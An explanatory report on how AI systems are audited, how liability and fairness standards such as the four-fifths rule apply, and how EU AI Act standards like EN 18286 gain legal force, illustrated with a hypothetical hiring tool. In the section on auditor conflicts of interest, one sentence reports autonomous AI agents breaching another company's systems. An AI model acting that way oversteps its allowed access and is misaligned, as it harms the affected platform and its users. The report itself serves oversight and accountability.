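# Auditing standards, liability rules and fairness standards for AI systems, and why they remain immature

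## What audits, liability rules and fairness standards are for

Companies use artificial intelligence (AI) to rank job applicants, set loan terms, read medical scans and answer customers. Laws and contracts increasingly require them to let someone check these systems, to show that the systems treat groups of people fairly, and to pay when a system does harm. Auditing standards, fairness standards and liability rules cover those demands. All three are older than modern AI, but their application to AI is recent and much of it remains unsettled.

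Hiring software illustrates all three subjects. Suppose a vendor sells an employer a tool that scores job applications and recommends whom to interview. (Under the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, the vendor is the tool's *provider* and the employer its *deployer*.) Before signing, the employer wants evidence that the tool works and does not disadvantage groups such as women or older applicants. The vendor wants a document it can show every customer. Applicants whom the tool ranks low want someone to be held responsible if the ranking was unlawful.

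### Audits and their near relatives

An audit compares evidence with requirements written beforehand. *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026), from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), defines an audit as a systematic, independent and documented process for obtaining objective evidence and judging how far it satisfies the audit criteria, which are the written requirements. According to *Conformity assessment* (2020), a vocabulary ISO publishes jointly with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), these criteria must exist before the work begins because the auditor needs them to obtain the relevant information.

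An evaluation is narrower than an audit because it only has to measure or describe some property of a system. For example, the vendor could run 10,000 old applications through the hiring tool and count how many women and how many men it recommends. *Audit Cards* (2025), a proposal on how to report such tests, uses "evaluation" for the assessment that an auditor runs on a model during an audit. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) adds the term "verification" for confirming that a particular claim is true, such as a vendor's claim that it tested the tool on applicants over 50. An audit may include both, but in an audit a qualified party also works through the evidence systematically and gives other people a conclusion to rely on.

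An impact assessment is an open-ended study of whom a tool could affect and how. ISO/IEC 42005, *Information technology* (2025), gives guidance on conducting one to any organisation that develops, provides or uses AI, and recommends repeating it throughout the system's life. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (Lam, Davidovic and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes audits from impact assessments by their results. An audit must end in a determination, such as pass or fail, on which others can act, whereas an impact assessment can end in a ranked list of risks. From such a list, the employer might learn that the tool could disadvantage people with career gaps, but not whether the disadvantage breaches any requirement.

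Certification, which may follow an audit, is a third party's formal statement that a product, process or organisation has fulfilled the requirements. The body that issued the statement can later withdraw it. According to ISO/IEC's vocabulary, this assurance does not by itself provide a contractual or other legal guarantee, which buyers of certified software could easily miss. For example, an employer with a certificate for its hiring tool can still lose a discrimination case.

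Audits also differ by who carries them out. A first-party audit is the vendor's check of its own tool, even if a paid consultant does the work under the vendor's control. A second-party audit comes from someone with an interest in using the product, here the employer or a firm acting for it. A third-party audit comes from a body that neither made the tool nor uses it. ISO's guidelines count audits by regulators as third-party, while the joint vocabulary lists some regulators as second parties because they represent users' interests. First-party audits can catch faults before release, but according to *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025), outsiders tend not to find them credible, partly because companies rarely share the results.

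Writers on AI do not keep to these meanings. The news organisation ProPublica analysed COMPAS, a program that US courts have used to predict reoffending. Verma and colleagues count this analysis as an audit, but it would not meet the test that Lam and colleagues apply, because the journalists had no formal access to the system. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) reserves "audit" for tests of the technology and uses "assurance" for those tests together with a review of the organisation's processes, partly because "audit" sounds punitive. So when a vendor advertises a tool as audited, the buyer first has to find out what the audit involved.

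### Negligence, strict liability and product liability

Liability rules determine who bears the cost of harm. Negligence is liability for harm that someone causes by failing to take reasonable care, meaning the care a reasonable person would have taken in the same circumstances. LibreTexts' *Negligence*, an open textbook, lists four elements that a claimant must establish: duty, breach, causation and damages. The defendant must have owed the claimant a duty to act reasonably and breached it, and the breach must have caused a loss that the law recognises.

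If someone slips on a ladder's slippery rungs and breaks an arm, a negligence claim requires them to show that a reasonable manufacturer would have made the rungs differently. Under strict liability, they must still show that the ladder was defective and that the defect caused the fall, but the manufacturer pays even if it took every sensible precaution.

Product liability rules make producers and sellers legally responsible for defective products, and they can draw on either principle. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026), a guide for lawyers, lists the main grounds in the United States as negligence, strict liability and breach of warranty, meaning a broken promise about the goods. A claimant can generally sue anyone in the chain of commerce, including a shop that sold the product without knowing of the defect.

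AI strains both principles. The ALI Adviser's *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, a page of the American Law Institute's project on the subject, presents conflicting scholarship. One article argues that negligence should be the main basis for holding developers of large general-purpose models to account, because it is the broadest and most flexible ground for a claim. Another reports that many scholars think AI's opacity will ordinarily make it infeasible to prove either carelessness or a defect, and that mainstream theory would then favour strict liability for the companies that distribute AI commercially. The dispute depends largely on what evidence is available, so the argument from opacity would be much weaker if outsiders could reliably reconstruct why a system failed.

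The ladder is also an imperfect comparison for the hiring tool. Product liability mainly concerns injury and property damage, and a rejected applicant has usually suffered neither. The applicant's natural claim is under discrimination law.

### Two kinds of discrimination, and what a fairness standard needs

US law separates disparate treatment from disparate impact. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected trait such as race, sex or age. A hiring tool that deducts points from every applicant over 50 does this. Disparate impact arises when a neutral practice burdens a protected group more than others without sufficient justification. A tool that marks down career gaps may screen out more women than men, even if it does not use sex as an input, because more women have taken time off to raise children. The employer may then have to justify the practice, for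 instance by showing that career gaps predict job performance. European law makes a similar distinction between direct and indirect discrimination.

An auditor can often detect disparate impact from the tool's recommendations alone, but has to examine the inputs and the reasons for a decision to establish disparate treatment. Deleting the column that records sex removes one route to disparate treatment but may leave the disparate impact unchanged.

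A fairness standard therefore has to specify both what to measure and how much inequality is too much. Suppose the tool recommends 60 of 200 men and 45 of 200 women. The selection rates are 30% and 22.5%, and dividing the lower by the higher gives an impact ratio of 0.75. Under the four-fifths rule, a US rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of adverse impact, so the tool has a problem. It would pass if the threshold were 0.7. A different measure, such as how often the tool rejects applicants who would have done the job well, could reverse the conclusion again.

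### Five tests of a mature standard

Financial auditing is the usual model for AI auditing. Lam and colleagues, who work at the auditing firm BABL AI, based their framework partly on it, and Brundage and colleagues use it as both a precedent and a warning. This report derives five tests of maturity from the comparison: agreed criteria, a qualified and independent assessor, access to the evidence, results that a second assessor would reproduce, and a consequence for failure. No standards body has adopted these tests as a set.

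An investor who reads an audited balance sheet can look up the accounting rules that the auditor applied. Lam and colleagues want AI audits to have similarly public criteria, precise enough that an auditor can form an unambiguous opinion on each from the available evidence. Research on AI auditing is a long way from that. Davis, Martin and Moon (2026), in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, reviewed 58 documents on audits that look beyond the model to how an AI system's parts, users and surroundings fit together. They counted 33 qualities that these audits set out to assess and more than 28 approaches to assessing them. Fewer than 5% of the documents referred to an established standard or certification. Because nearly two-thirds of the documents were proposals for audits and the search dates from November 2024, the figures describe a young research field better than current commercial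 practice.

Assessors need both training and independence from the company they audit. Davis and colleagues note that third-party auditors in aerospace must complete a set course in the industry's quality standard, whereas over half of the AI documents they examined gave auditors no explicit role. Independence is harder to define because companies commonly pay their own auditors. Lam and colleagues accept either an auditor with no contract with the company or one paid under rigorous safeguards against conflicts of interest. Brundage and colleagues cite the collapses of the energy company Enron and the payments company Wirecard as examples from financial auditing of what happens when auditors earn most of their revenue from a few large clients.

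Financial auditors routinely read confidential records, but AI auditors often cannot, because developers decide who gets access to their models and in what form, as *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes in its survey of earlier research. The hiring tool is harder to audit because the vendor holds the model, while the employer holds the records of who applied and who got the job. An auditor who sees only one of these can miss a fault that shows up only when the two are examined together. Only about a quarter of the documents that Davis and colleagues reviewed discussed explicit involvement of outside vendors.

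Reproducibility is the test a casual buyer is least likely to think of. Under ISO's guidelines, one purpose of auditing principles is to help auditors working independently reach similar conclusions in similar circumstances. Two auditors of the hiring tool could, in good faith, report different ratios because they divided the applicants into different age bands or disagreed on whether to count people who withdrew halfway. Lam and colleagues found no consensus on procedure and warned that audit quality would vary as a result.

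Finally, failing an audit must have consequences. A certifier can withdraw a certificate, a regulator can impose a fine, and customers can go elsewhere if they learn of the result. Often they do not, because most AI auditing efforts publish neither outcomes nor procedures, according to Lam and colleagues, often because of confidentiality agreements with clients. Auditors must also have something to lose. Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke accreditation, modeled on the US board that oversees the auditors of public companies.

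An audit that met all five tests could still be wrong. Financial auditing comes closer to meeting them than AI auditing does, but it still has what accountants call an expectations gap, in which the public believes that a clean audit rules out fraud while auditors see their task as more modest.

### How the three subjects depend on each other

An auditor cannot fail the hiring tool without a definition of failure. If neither the law nor the contract sets a threshold, the auditor can report an impact ratio of 0.75 and leave the employer to interpret it. For bias, the first of the five tests therefore depends on the fairness standard.

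A court has a similar need. Suppose a group of applicants wins a discrimination claim, and the employer tries to recover the money from the vendor of its hiring software, arguing that the vendor tested the product carelessly. (Local law determines whether the employer can claim negligence or only sue under the contract.) The judge has to decide what a careful vendor would have done. For ladders, written rules provide part of the answer. *Product Liability*, a business textbook from VCU Pressbooks, explains that US workplace safety standards call for rungs that are corrugated or have a skid-resistant covering, and that a manufacturer that ignores them may be liable for negligence per se, a doctrine that treats breaking a safety rule as carelessness in itself. A court that lacks an equally specific rule on testing hiring software has to work out the standard of care from expert witnesses and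 industry custom, and a young industry has few established customs.

Credible audits could supply some of what is missing. Brundage and colleagues argue that companies adopting the most capable AI systems risk a court later finding their decisions negligent, and that an independent audit lets them document reasonable care in advance. Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that assess or insure AI and would gain from wider auditing. Their argument also applies to the employer in the example, but its force depends on the quality of the audit. A judge can learn little about whether the employer was careful from an audit against vague criteria.

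An insurer needs both audits and liability rules to price a policy for the vendor. Testing and audits help it estimate how often the tool will go wrong, and the cost of each failure depends on the liability rules. Brundage and colleagues report that some insurers have responded to the uncertainty by excluding AI-related harm altogether. They expect audits to provide the standardised data that underwriters lack, and they cite a proposed underwriting standard from the AI Underwriting Company, an insurance start-up, as a sign that insurers could offer better terms to businesses that build on audited models. Liability and insurance also affect demand for audits, because a vendor that expects neither a lawsuit nor a higher premium has little financial reason to pay for a thorough audit when a cheap one will satisfy its customers.

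## Choosing the standard to audit against

Whoever commissions an audit has to choose the criteria before the auditor can begin. For an AI system already in use, the usual candidates are ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard; the AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST); and EN 18286:2026, a European standard written for the AI Act. All three mainly cover how an organisation works, and none sets a figure, such as a minimum impact ratio, that the hiring tool from the previous section would have to reach.

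| Document | What it requires | Certificate | Testing of the system itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | A management system for AI | Available from certification bodies | The company chooses its own tests and pass marks |
| NIST framework | Nothing; it recommends outcomes | None | Recommended, without pass marks |
| EN 18286 | A quality management system for meeting the AI Act | Outsiders can audit against it, but the Act rarely requires this | Required, with the detail left to the provider and to other standards |

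### What each document asks of a company

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is a management-system standard, which means it covers how an organisation runs its processes. A company that adopts it must write an AI policy, assess the risks of its systems and their effects on people, assign responsibilities, audit itself and correct the faults it finds. An annex lists 38 controls, such as recording where data came from. The company selects the controls that fit its risks and justifies leaving out the rest. One control requires the company to define how it will test a system, through verification and validation, and by what criteria. A certification body can then audit the company and issue a certificate, typically for three years with yearly checks.

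NIST's framework, first published in January 2023, is voluntary. It groups its recommendations under four functions: govern (set policies and responsibilities), map (work out the system's context and risks), measure (test and track those risks) and manage (act on them). The measure function comes closest to an examination of the system. It recommends, for example, that the organisation evaluate fairness and bias and document the results. However, the organisation decides how much risk it will tolerate. NIST does not certify anyone against the framework, so a vendor that advertises "NIST compliance" is reporting its own judgement or a consultant's.

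EN 18286 resembles ISO/IEC 42001 in structure but has a different purpose. The European Committee for Standardization's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), which reproduces the October 2025 draft, equates quality with meeting every duty the AI Act places on providers. A company therefore starts from its legal obligations. It must address risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and its procedures must cover the system's whole life, including suppliers, design changes, monitoring after sale and reports of serious incidents.

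This difference is why the EU did not simply adopt the international standard. According to the European Commission, the goals and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001 do not match the quality management system that the Act requires. A company that holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate can reuse some of its work, because an annex to the European draft maps the clauses of one standard to the other, but the certificate gives the company no special standing under the Act.

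The right choice depends on who will rely on the audit. An employer comparing vendors of hiring tools might ask for an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, which at least records an outsider's opinion. A US company that wants to organise its own work and doesn't need to prove anything to customers can use NIST's framework for free. Providers of high-risk systems in the EU have the strongest reason to choose EN 18286. But an employer that wants to know whether a hiring tool picks good candidates needs criteria for the tool itself.

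International standards offer only partial help. Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards authorities, lists published ISO/IEC documents on narrower subjects, such as neural network robustness and the treatment of unwanted bias. As of July 2026, it listed a series on testing AI and guidance on designing assessment schemes for AI systems, rather than organisations, as still under development.

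### How a certified company can sell a bad tool

Suppose the hiring vendor holds a valid ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and its written procedure requires a test before each release. A release passes if the impact ratio between women and men is at least 0.7 and the tool is at least as accurate as the previous version.

The vendor tests a new release on 400 past applicants, 100 of whom could do the job well. The tool recommends men and women at the same rates as in the previous section, so the impact ratio is again 0.75. Of the 105 people it recommends, 30 could do the job well, only slightly more than the 26 or so expected from choosing 105 applicants at random. The tool therefore misses 70 of the 100 strong applicants, and its impact ratio is below the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8. The release still passes both of the vendor's tests because the previous version found only 29 strong applicants.

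The certifier's auditor asks for the procedure, the test report, the manager's approval and the log of complaints, and finds them all in order. The auditor can question whether the vendor's risk assessment justifies a threshold of 0.7, but ISO/IEC 42001 contains no number that would settle the question. The certificate remains valid, but it confirms only that the vendor runs the process it describes.

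EN 18286 would give the auditor a firmer basis for judging the tool. The AI Act requires high-risk systems to be appropriately accurate and providers to examine their data for bias, and the vendor's quality system has to cover those duties. An auditor could reasonably conclude that a tool hardly better than chance is not appropriately accurate. But the Act does not set a number for "appropriate" either, so a second auditor might be more lenient about a tool that found 40 strong applicants.

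The employer can close much of this gap in its contract. It could require the vendor to test each release on the employer's own applicants from the past year, and could specify the measure, the minimum result and what happens if the tool falls short. An auditor could then fail the tool for missing that minimum, even if the vendor's paperwork was perfect.

### How a European standard gains legal force

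Articles 9 to 15 of the AI Act set requirements for high-risk systems, covering risk management, data, documentation, logging, transparency, human oversight, and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Article 17 requires their providers to have a quality management system. These articles are too general to serve as a test plan, so the EU relies on standards to supply the detail.

The process begins with a standardisation request, in which the Commission asks European standards bodies to write specifications for particular legal requirements. For the AI Act, it sent a request covering ten areas to CEN and its electrotechnical counterpart, CENELEC, in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. The final text of the Act did not appear until July 2024, so the drafters spent the first year working towards a law that could still change. The Commission issued a revised request in 2025. The Council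 of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), a set of slides from the drafting committee, gives the new deadline as August 2026.

That committee is CEN-CENELEC JTC 21, which CEN and CENELEC founded in 2021. Experts join it through their national standards organisations. Commission officials attend its meetings and comment on whether the drafts fit the law, but they do not write the drafts.

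Once a draft is mature, the national standards organisations hold an enquiry, in which they consult the public and vote on the draft. The committee normally revises the draft in response to comments and puts the result to a formal vote. EN 18286 followed this route. According to the law firm CMS's *The first draft AI Act standard for public consultation*, the draft came out on 30 October 2025. National members approved the final text in June 2026.

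After a standard is approved and published, it has no legal effect until the Commission confirms that the text reflects the Act and publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. A provider that follows the standard then benefits from a *presumption of conformity*, which means authorities must treat it as meeting the corresponding legal requirements unless they can show otherwise. A provider can choose another way to comply, but then it has to show that it meets the requirements.

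The presumption covers only the requirements that the standard addresses. EN 18286 mainly addresses Article 17. The hiring vendor could follow it fully and still have to prove, without relying on any cited standard, that its data and the tool's accuracy meet Articles 10 and 15.

### Has the Commission cited EN 18286?

According to Digital Policy Alert, a service that tracks regulation, the Official Journal cited the first harmonised standard under the AI Act on 14 October 2026, when it published Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research service briefing updated on 21 October 2026, also places the standard's publication in October and describes the other standards as still under development.

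Earlier sources conflict, partly because they date from between the approval and the citation. In July 2026 the British standards body BSI was already advertising a presumption of conformity, while CEN's page for the draft still listed its status as "Not Harmonized". The word "harmonised" adds to the confusion because EU law uses it for any European standard written in response to a Commission request under EU product law, even before citation. In that sense, CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) was correct to call EN 18286 a harmonised standard in July. This report uses the term only for standards cited in the Official Journal, because citation is what changes a provider's legal position.

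Danish Standards runs JTC 21's secretariat. Its *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (2026) gives the stage that most of the other drafts had reached in July 2026. The table combines this information with the Luxembourg data sheet. The prefix "prEN" marks a draft.

| Subject | Document | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management | EN 18286 | Published in July 2026, cited in October 2026 |
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | Enquiry until 30 July 2026 |
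| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | Enquiry until 30 July 2026 |
| Trustworthiness: logging | prEN 18229-1 | Enquiry until 20 August 2026 |
| Trustworthiness: transparency and human oversight | prEN 18229-2 and 18229-3 | Under development in July 2026 |
| Computer vision | prEN 18281 | Enquiry complete; committee reviewing comments in July 2026 |
| Bias | prEN 18283 | With the Commission in July 2026; enquiry expected in September |
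| Data quality and governance | prEN 18284 | With the Commission in July 2026; enquiry expected in September |
| Conformity assessment | prEN 18285 | Under development in July 2026 |

The number of documents JTC 21 has published is a poor guide to progress on the Act. By July 2026 it had published 18, including technical reports and a standard on the competence of professional AI ethicists, but only EN 18286 gives providers a presumption of conformity.

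An auditor can use one of the drafts as criteria if the client agrees and the audit report identifies the version. This may be better than inventing criteria, particularly for risk management, where the draft has already reached public consultation. But the committee can still change its drafts, and a provider that passes such an audit gains no legal presumption.

### When a provider may assess its own system

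Before selling a high-risk system in the EU, a provider must complete a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the AI Act's requirements. For most of the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, including hiring, education and credit scoring, the provider carries out this check itself, which makes it a first-party audit. The provider reviews its own quality management system and technical documentation, signs a declaration of conformity and puts the CE marking on the product. A CE marking on hiring software therefore doesn't show that anyone outside the provider has examined it.

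The exception within Annex III is biometrics, which includes remote identification, sorting people by sensitive traits and recognising emotions. A provider of these systems may assess itself only if it has fully applied harmonised standards, or equivalent specifications from the Commission, that cover the requirements for the system. Otherwise it needs a notified body, an independent organisation designated by a national authority. EN 18286 is not enough for self-assessment because it covers the provider's quality system, not the requirements in Articles 9 to 15. Because standards for those requirements are missing, biometric systems must be assessed by a notified body, while a hiring vendor can still assess its own tool without them.

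Besides examining procedures, a notified body reviews the technical documentation, can obtain the provider's training and test data, and can run its own tests if the provider's evidence is inadequate. It is therefore much more likely than a management-system certifier to discover that a system performs badly.

AI in regulated products follows a third route. If an AI system is a safety component of a medical device, for instance, the provider uses the assessment procedure in medical device law. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, clarifies that adding high-risk AI to a product does not automatically require a notified body. Manufacturers can still rely on harmonised standards instead if the product's own law allows it. The product route also takes priority if the same system falls under Annex III.

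The amendment is also meant to prevent a shortage of assessors. Notified bodies that already work under the product laws may, under certain conditions, assess high-risk AI for 18 months from 27 July 2026 without a separate designation under the AI Act. That period ends in January 2028, about six months before the duties for AI in products begin. Bodies that want to continue will need the designation.

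### The decision to let drafts skip the formal vote

In October 2025, with the first deadline missed and the Act's high-risk duties due the following August, the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC agreed on exceptional measures. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, a small group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish six of the most delayed drafts, which would then go to the working groups for final comments. If a draft was approved at the enquiry stage, CEN and CENELEC would publish it without a formal vote, and the committee would address comments from the enquiry in the standard's next version.

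The two organisations defended the package as a temporary response to urgent demand. They aimed to have the standards available by the last quarter of 2026. Every draft would still go through a public enquiry, so national members and other interested parties could object. The difficulties the committee listed in its slides from the previous month are also a practical argument for a small group. They include the technical novelty of the work, the time needed for consensus and the many experts new to standards drafting.

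The main objection to the shortcut is that problems raised in comments may go uncorrected before publication. A national body may support a draft overall but point out that one clause is unworkable. In the normal procedure, the committee can fix the clause before the formal vote. Under the shortcut, the clause can remain in the published standard until a later edition. If the Commission then cites that standard, a provider can claim a presumption of conformity by following a clause that experts had already identified as faulty. The Commission should catch a clause that contradicts the Act when it reviews the standard, but it may miss one that is merely vague or hard to test.

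Transparency is also a concern, because a small group can settle questions that would otherwise come up in open working groups. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) shows that the issue extends beyond the shortcut. The Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, made the request on 27 November after an inquiry that also covered inclusiveness.

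Danish Standards confirms that EN 18286 passed a formal vote, so it did not need the shortcut. The case for using the shortcut on later drafts weakened in July 2026, when the EU postponed the duties that had made the standards so urgent. Pressure for speed remains, however. According to EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026), the Commission proposed in October to speed up European standard-setting as a whole and give smaller companies more representation in it.

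### The new dates for high-risk systems

Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026. It postponed the start of the duties for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

In the regulation's preamble, the European Union gives missing standards as a principal reason for the Annex III postponement. It says that standards, common specifications and alternative guidance were all late, and that keeping the original date risked significantly increasing companies' costs. It also cites delays in setting up national authorities, so the whole problem would not have been solved even if standards had been on time. The law firm Cooley calls the delay in standards the main reason for the postponement, since companies would otherwise have had to demonstrate compliance without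 finished benchmarks.

Harmonised standards are voluntary, so a provider could legally have read Articles 9 to 15 and devised its own way to meet them. The main obstacles were cost and uncertainty. Large companies with experienced legal teams might have managed. A small vendor would have had to pay for the same legal interpretation, then risk an authority disagreeing with it.

The Commission's November 2025 proposal would have linked the start of the duties to the availability of standards or other support. The final regulation uses fixed dates instead, so the duties will begin in December 2027 even if the standards are late again, unless the EU changes the law a second time.

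The timetable is tight. EN 18286 took almost a year from the start of its enquiry to its citation in the Official Journal. If the drafts on bias and data quality entered enquiry in September 2026 as planned and move at the same speed, they will be cited in about September 2027, leaving providers roughly three months to apply them. Skipping the formal vote could save some time, but with the drawback already described.

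A system lawfully on the EU market before the relevant date can stay there without meeting the new requirements, and its provider can sell more units of the same type and model, as long as the design does not change significantly. A hiring vendor that significantly redesigns its model in 2028 would lose this exemption.

A vendor that expects to fall under the duties must fill the gaps in its criteria before the last standard is published, because Article 17 requires its quality management system to set out how it will meet any requirement that harmonised standards do not fully cover. For the hiring tool, this means writing down an accuracy target and a limit on unequal selection rates, with reasons for both, and recording test results against them. An auditor can check the tool against those figures now, and the vendor can revise them when the European standards on data and bias are final.

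## Choosing an auditor and giving it enough access

Once the hiring vendor has written down an accuracy target and a limit on unequal selection rates, an auditor has to check whether the tool meets them. The auditor needs to understand both AI and auditing, and should have nothing to gain from a pass. They also need enough access to the system, because even an excellent auditor learns little from a sales demonstration.

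### Who may call themselves an AI auditor

Almost anyone can audit an AI system for now, but California will be stricter from 2029. According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), a law signed in September creates a state registry and bars unregistered people from "covered AI audits", meaning assessments of internal controls, processes or systems needed for compliance with state law. An audit that an employer orders purely for its own reassurance seems to fall outside that definition.

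A companion law lets organisations apply for official designation as independent verifiers of AI. Applicants must demonstrate expertise, independence and documented methods, but no company has to hire a designated verifier (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026, *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*). The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed both laws because they set up a Californian regime while national and international standards are still developing. The objection has some force, because a state cannot judge an auditor's methods without some standard for good ones, and the field has not agreed on one.

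Individuals can also earn credentials. PECB (2026), a company that certifies professionals, gained British accreditation in August for its ISO/IEC 42001 lead-auditor qualification. TRECCERT has American accreditation for a competing one. Both qualifications concern management systems, so they are weak evidence that the holder can test a hiring model for bias.

*Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), the first comprehensive survey of the field, described a similarly loose market. The researchers catalogued 438 people and 189 organisations involved in AI auditing or closely related work. They interviewed leading figures at no more than ten organisations, then sent a questionnaire to contacts at all 189. Only 56 of the 152 people who replied had taken part in an audit, so the survey is better evidence of opinion around the field than of auditors' daily practice. It found that large technology companies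 commonly audited their own systems but seldom published the results, and that few auditors had any widely adopted standards to follow. One interviewee, Meredith Whittaker of the AI Now Institute, said that AI auditing "isn't really a thing at this point". The paper's recommendations included compulsory independent audits against clear standards, disclosure of key findings and a formal system for evaluating auditors.

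Newer surveys suggest slow progress. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* cites field scans, some as recent as 2025, in which auditors still lacked shared standards, tools and protections. Davis and colleagues reviewed audits, many of them only proposals, and most had no external, independent auditor.

### What ISO/IEC 42006 requires of certifiers

Formal evaluation of auditors is most advanced for certification against ISO/IEC 42001. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, sets the rules for the certifiers. ISO (2025) describes it as a supplement to ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for bodies that certify management systems. India's accreditation board, NABCB, reproduces clauses from both standards in its checklist for applicants, *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026).

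Each auditor needs a university-level education or the equivalent, at least four years of full-time work in information technology or data protection, and at least one year of work related to AI systems. Auditors also need 24 hours of relevant training and recent experience of auditing management systems. Team leaders must normally have experience of ISO/IEC 42001 audits, but three information-security audits may count instead during a transition period that can last through 2027. An employer relying on a certificate today could reasonably ask how many AI audits the team leader had done.

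The independence rules mainly stop certifiers from auditing their own work. A certifier may not advise its certification clients on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk, or carry out their internal audits under any name. It may point out a weakness but not recommend a specific fix. The people who did the audit may not decide whether to grant the certificate. The certifier must also have insurance or an equivalent arrangement, in proportion to its clients' turnover, against losses caused by failures in its certification work. This does not cover harm done by a client's product.

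The rules on access are more permissive. Before the audit, the certifier asks the client whether it will withhold anything confidential, such as source code or raw data. The certifier decides whether it can do an adequate audit without the material, and must refuse if it cannot. This leaves a hard judgement to a business that loses a fee by refusing. The rules require the certifier to gather evidence through interviews, observation and reading documents, so it can comply without ever running the hiring tool.

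### What accreditation adds

Accreditation is an assessment by a national body, such as UKAS in the United Kingdom or ANAB in the United States, of whether a certifier is competent, impartial and consistent. ANAB's *ISO/IEC 42001 Artificial Intelligence Management Systems* lists ISO/IEC 42006 among the requirements for certifiers of AI management systems.

The system for accrediting certifiers is young. *Pilot-First Pathway to AI Management Systems Accreditation Readiness* (Sartoretto, 2025) reports that Canada's accreditation body approved its first certifier, MHM Advisory, while ISO/IEC 42006 was still a draft. In November 2025, BSI announced that it was the first certifier to gain UKAS accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 (BSI, 2025). UKAS had seven certifiers in its first group and 12 more in a second.

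A principal at MHM Advisory warned buyers about cheap certificates from unaccredited firms, because nobody independent has checked those firms' competence or impartiality. The warning is sensible, even though MHM Advisory profits from it. However, accreditation does not involve testing the client's AI systems, and under the general standard a management-system audit "is not a legal compliance audit". The Canadian pilot also showed how little ISO/IEC 42001 specifies by itself. Its organisers concluded that higher-risk uses need additional schemes with testable criteria and sampling rules, as food safety already has.

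A buyer can check some things without technical knowledge. Certifiers must normally confirm, on request, whether a certificate is valid, which standard it refers to and what it covers. If the vendor's certificate covers only its London office and a different team builds the hiring tool in Leeds, the certificate has little bearing on the purchase. A certification mark on the tool itself is a bad sign, because the rules forbid certified companies from putting it there.

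### When the audited company chooses and pays

Suppose three firms offer to audit the hiring tool, and the vendor knows from other clients that one of them rarely fails anyone. The vendor can hire the lenient firm and rehire it next year. The stricter firms then lose business or become more lenient themselves. This can happen without anyone lying, because an auditor can please its client by agreeing to examine only a narrow question.

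Pymetrics, which makes software for screening job candidates, hired researchers as contractors to examine its code and test its performance on deliberately biased data. The researchers published their methods and results. *Who Audits the Auditors?* reports that many in the research community objected when pymetrics marketed the work as a third-party audit, because the company had funded it and several employees were co-authors. HireVue, another screening company, commissioned an audit based on documents and interviews. Critics accused HireVue of misrepresenting the findings and putting the full report behind a non-disclosure agreement. The pymetrics audit was more useful to outsiders because they could examine the methods behind its conclusions.

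The label "third-party" does not show whether the audited organisation hired the auditor, because definitions differ. ISO classes certifiers as third parties even though their clients pay them. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) reserves the term for auditors whom the audited organisation did not hire.

Companies can also restrict an inquiry through its terms. After autonomous OpenAI agents breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, three researchers carried out the only external investigation. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reports that the investigators had six days at OpenAI's offices and seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report. Investigators who were more independent would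 have faced the same limits.

### Four remedies

Under pooled funding, companies pay into a common fund and its administrator pays the auditors, so an auditor's next fee does not depend on giving a favourable result. Kalkar and colleagues propose setting aside part of such a fund to pay for a second opinion when a finding is contested. However, vendors with poor tools have reason to avoid a voluntary fund, and making it compulsory requires legislation.

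If a public body assigned auditors, vendors could no longer shop around for a lenient one. But the public body might choose badly, so it would need enough expertise to avoid sending an image-recognition specialist to audit hiring software, and enough political independence to resist pressure to go easy on a favoured company.

Making auditors liable for false assurance would give them a financial reason to fail bad systems. Lam and colleagues list this as a possible safeguard but warn that auditors face uncertain liability while the field lacks standard practices. A cautious firm might respond by wording its conclusions so narrowly that nobody could rely on them. A US federal discussion draft from June 2026 would instead protect licensed verifiers of the most capable models from lawsuits, except in cases of wilful misconduct.

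Rotation limits how long one auditor can serve the same client. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms, the limit is ten consecutive years. A new auditor can expose assumptions that the previous one had stopped questioning, but must first learn the system, and few qualified replacements exist. The company still chooses the next auditor, so rotation does little to address the original conflict of interest.

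Brundage and colleagues recommend simpler measures, including disclosure of financial relationships, standard terms of engagement and waiting periods for people who move between auditing and industry. The employer in the example could adopt several of these by contract. It could choose the auditor itself, set a fee that doesn't depend on the result and require the vendor to release the full report. This would be a second-party audit, but the vendor would have less influence over it than over a third-party audit it had arranged itself.

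### The clearinghouse proposal and a warning about scope

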